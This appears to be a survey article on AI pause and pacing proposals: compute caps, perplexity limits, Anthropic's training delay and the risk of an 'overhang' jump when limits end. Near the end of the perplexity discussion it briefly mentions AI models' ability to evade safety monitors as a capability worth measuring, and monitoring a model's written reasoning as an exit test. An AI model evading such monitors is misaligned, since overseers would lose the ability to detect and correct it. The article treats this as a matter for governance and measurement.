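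Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, raise the more practical worry that a rival might steal algorithms that developers had discovered but were not allowed to use. The jump could then happen in a country or company that had never agreed to the pause. They still support limits on training. An overhang makes a pause harmful only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and no jump occurs if the limits last or governments lift them gradually.

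Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to stop AI progress and then resume it in a worse position. He sees more promise in "pacing", which means choosing how fast development goes instead of stopping it. Pacing can also create an overhang, but a smaller one if developers keep using most of what they discover.

### Whether a cap on training compute would store more

Data from late 2026 have strengthened the case that algorithms matter more than the size of training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, fewer than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI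 research.

Progress has also accelerated since Ho and colleagues made their estimate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training, about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 to 2025. This doesn't translate directly into algorithmic efficiency, because larger training runs also improve predictions. But if efficiency were now rising tenfold a year, a three-year pause that left research unchanged would allow a jump of about 2,700-fold instead of 600-fold.

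A cap on capability would leave a larger overhang, but a cap on training compute alone would not, because developers could keep using new algorithms as they appeared. If a law forbids training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, developers can still use every new algorithm in runs below the limit. In the example, effective compute would legally grow 216-fold in three years. Ending the cap would release only the additional hardware, worth 2.7-fold at the old level of spending or 27-fold if the stock of chips had kept tripling. Without any measure, gains of that size would take about four months and one year, respectively.

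When more AI progress comes from algorithms, a compute cap slows AI less and leaves less room for a jump when it ends. In the example, the cap slows progress by just under half. The main exception is algorithms that work well only in very large training runs, since developers could not use them until the cap ended.

A fixed cap also covers fewer dangerous models over time. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, after about 15 months developers need only a tenth as many calculations to get the same result. Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for regulation from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ calculations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. At that rate, the lower threshold would offset only about 15 months of efficiency gains.

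This is a problem for agreements that rely on counting chips. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong worries that small, unmonitored data centres may soon be able to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covers most Claude models but not necessarily the strongest. As requirements fell, smaller data centres would still eventually be able to train such models, unless governments also restricted research or repeatedly lowered the threshold.

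### What the pause proposals freeze

The broadest proposals would stop nearly everything that could lead to superintelligence. In October 2025, the *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing it. A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft international agreement, known as Plan S, that would limit training runs, track AI chips and forbid research that brings superintelligence closer. Because it restricts all three inputs, it would leave the smallest overhang if it worked. It would also be hard to enforce, because research is harder for inspectors to monitor than chips.

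In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the non-profit AI Futures Project, the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the aim as making the world ready for superintelligence when it comes.

Several later proposals are narrower. Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Larsen and Dean would let each developer use at most 15 percent of its computing power to make AI more capable (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but announced two limits on his own company. Lifland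 thinks these do not go far enough and wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

| Proposal | What it restricts | When it would end or relax |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Developing superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support |
| MIRI's Plan S | Large training runs, chips and some research | Development can proceed without catastrophic risks |
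| Pachocki | Models beyond a set perplexity | A concrete advance in understanding and monitoring AI |
| Larsen and Dean | Computing power for capabilities research | A lasting agreement replaces the cap |
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of its next model | January 2027 at the earliest, if the company is satisfied with safety and security |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Using new models to improve AI | After 14 days |
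| Lifland | AI research and development | An international deal takes over, or talks clearly fail |

Of the narrow proposals, Pachocki's limit is the most likely to leave developers with a stock of unused algorithms, because they could keep improving their methods without using them to train models that predict text better. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on pretraining. The overhang would still be smaller than under a full cap on capability, because developers could keep improving models after pretraining. Kaplan's figures, which Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, show how large those improvements can be. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of capability. Instead of text prediction, Kaplan proposes measuring capability after all training, the ability to evade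 safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

A perplexity limit also needs someone to judge whether developers comply. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into smaller pieces than OpenAI's, so the two companies' figures are not directly comparable. Developers could game the measure, too. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z and so has infinite perplexity on ordinary text.

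Developers could still accumulate hardware under the 15 percent cap. In Larsen and Dean's example, a developer spends 64 percent of its computing power on capabilities research and has to cut that to 15 percent. If the cap later ended, the developer could shift the chips back almost at once and have 4.3 times as much computing power for research. By Greenblatt's formula, research would then go about 1.9 times as fast. The cap also loosens as developers grow. If a developer's total computing power quadrupled in a year, 15 percent of the new total would be nearly as much as 64 percent of the old one. Larsen and Dean estimate that the cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year, and they want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable.

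Anthropic's limits are too small to leave much of an overhang. The company delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the alignment of its models, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). At 24-fold growth a year, six weeks of progress is a gain of about 1.4-fold. Amodei calls the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security falls short. Anthropic also waits 14 days before using a finished model for research, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that this wait could grow over time. Because the model is already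 finished, the stored gain is available as soon as the wait ends.

Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on new data centres, which would freeze hardware but not research. Capabilities would keep rising as developers ran better algorithms on the chips they already had. After the moratorium ended, growth in hardware would resume fairly gradually because data centres take time to build. It could resume quickly if manufacturers had stockpiled chips or if many existing data centres had room for more.

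Another option is to pause only when a danger appears. IFP, an American think tank, proposes thresholds for AI that automates AI research. A developer that crossed one would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers. This avoids the downsides of an early pause, but the threshold has to be low enough for developers to react in time.

Some exit conditions are easier to check than others. A 14-day wait is easy to verify but ends whether or not the model is safe. "Broad scientific consensus" addresses the danger itself, but people could argue for years about whether it exists. Pachocki's proposal would have a definite test if developers agreed beforehand which advance in monitoring was enough. His example is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Anthropic judges for itself whether it has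 met its standard, although it has begun to admit outside evaluators.

Most of the proposals have conditions for ending the restrictions but no schedule for what happens next. Lifland is an exception, since he would resume development only as fast as necessary to avoid losing to China if talks with it failed. That would limit the jump, but the speed would depend on what each country believed about the other's progress. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland proposes that developers regularly report how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the reports. If both countries took part, each could see, before a stronger model appeared, whether the other was moving chips back to capabilities research. The audits would miss any data centre that a country had hidden.
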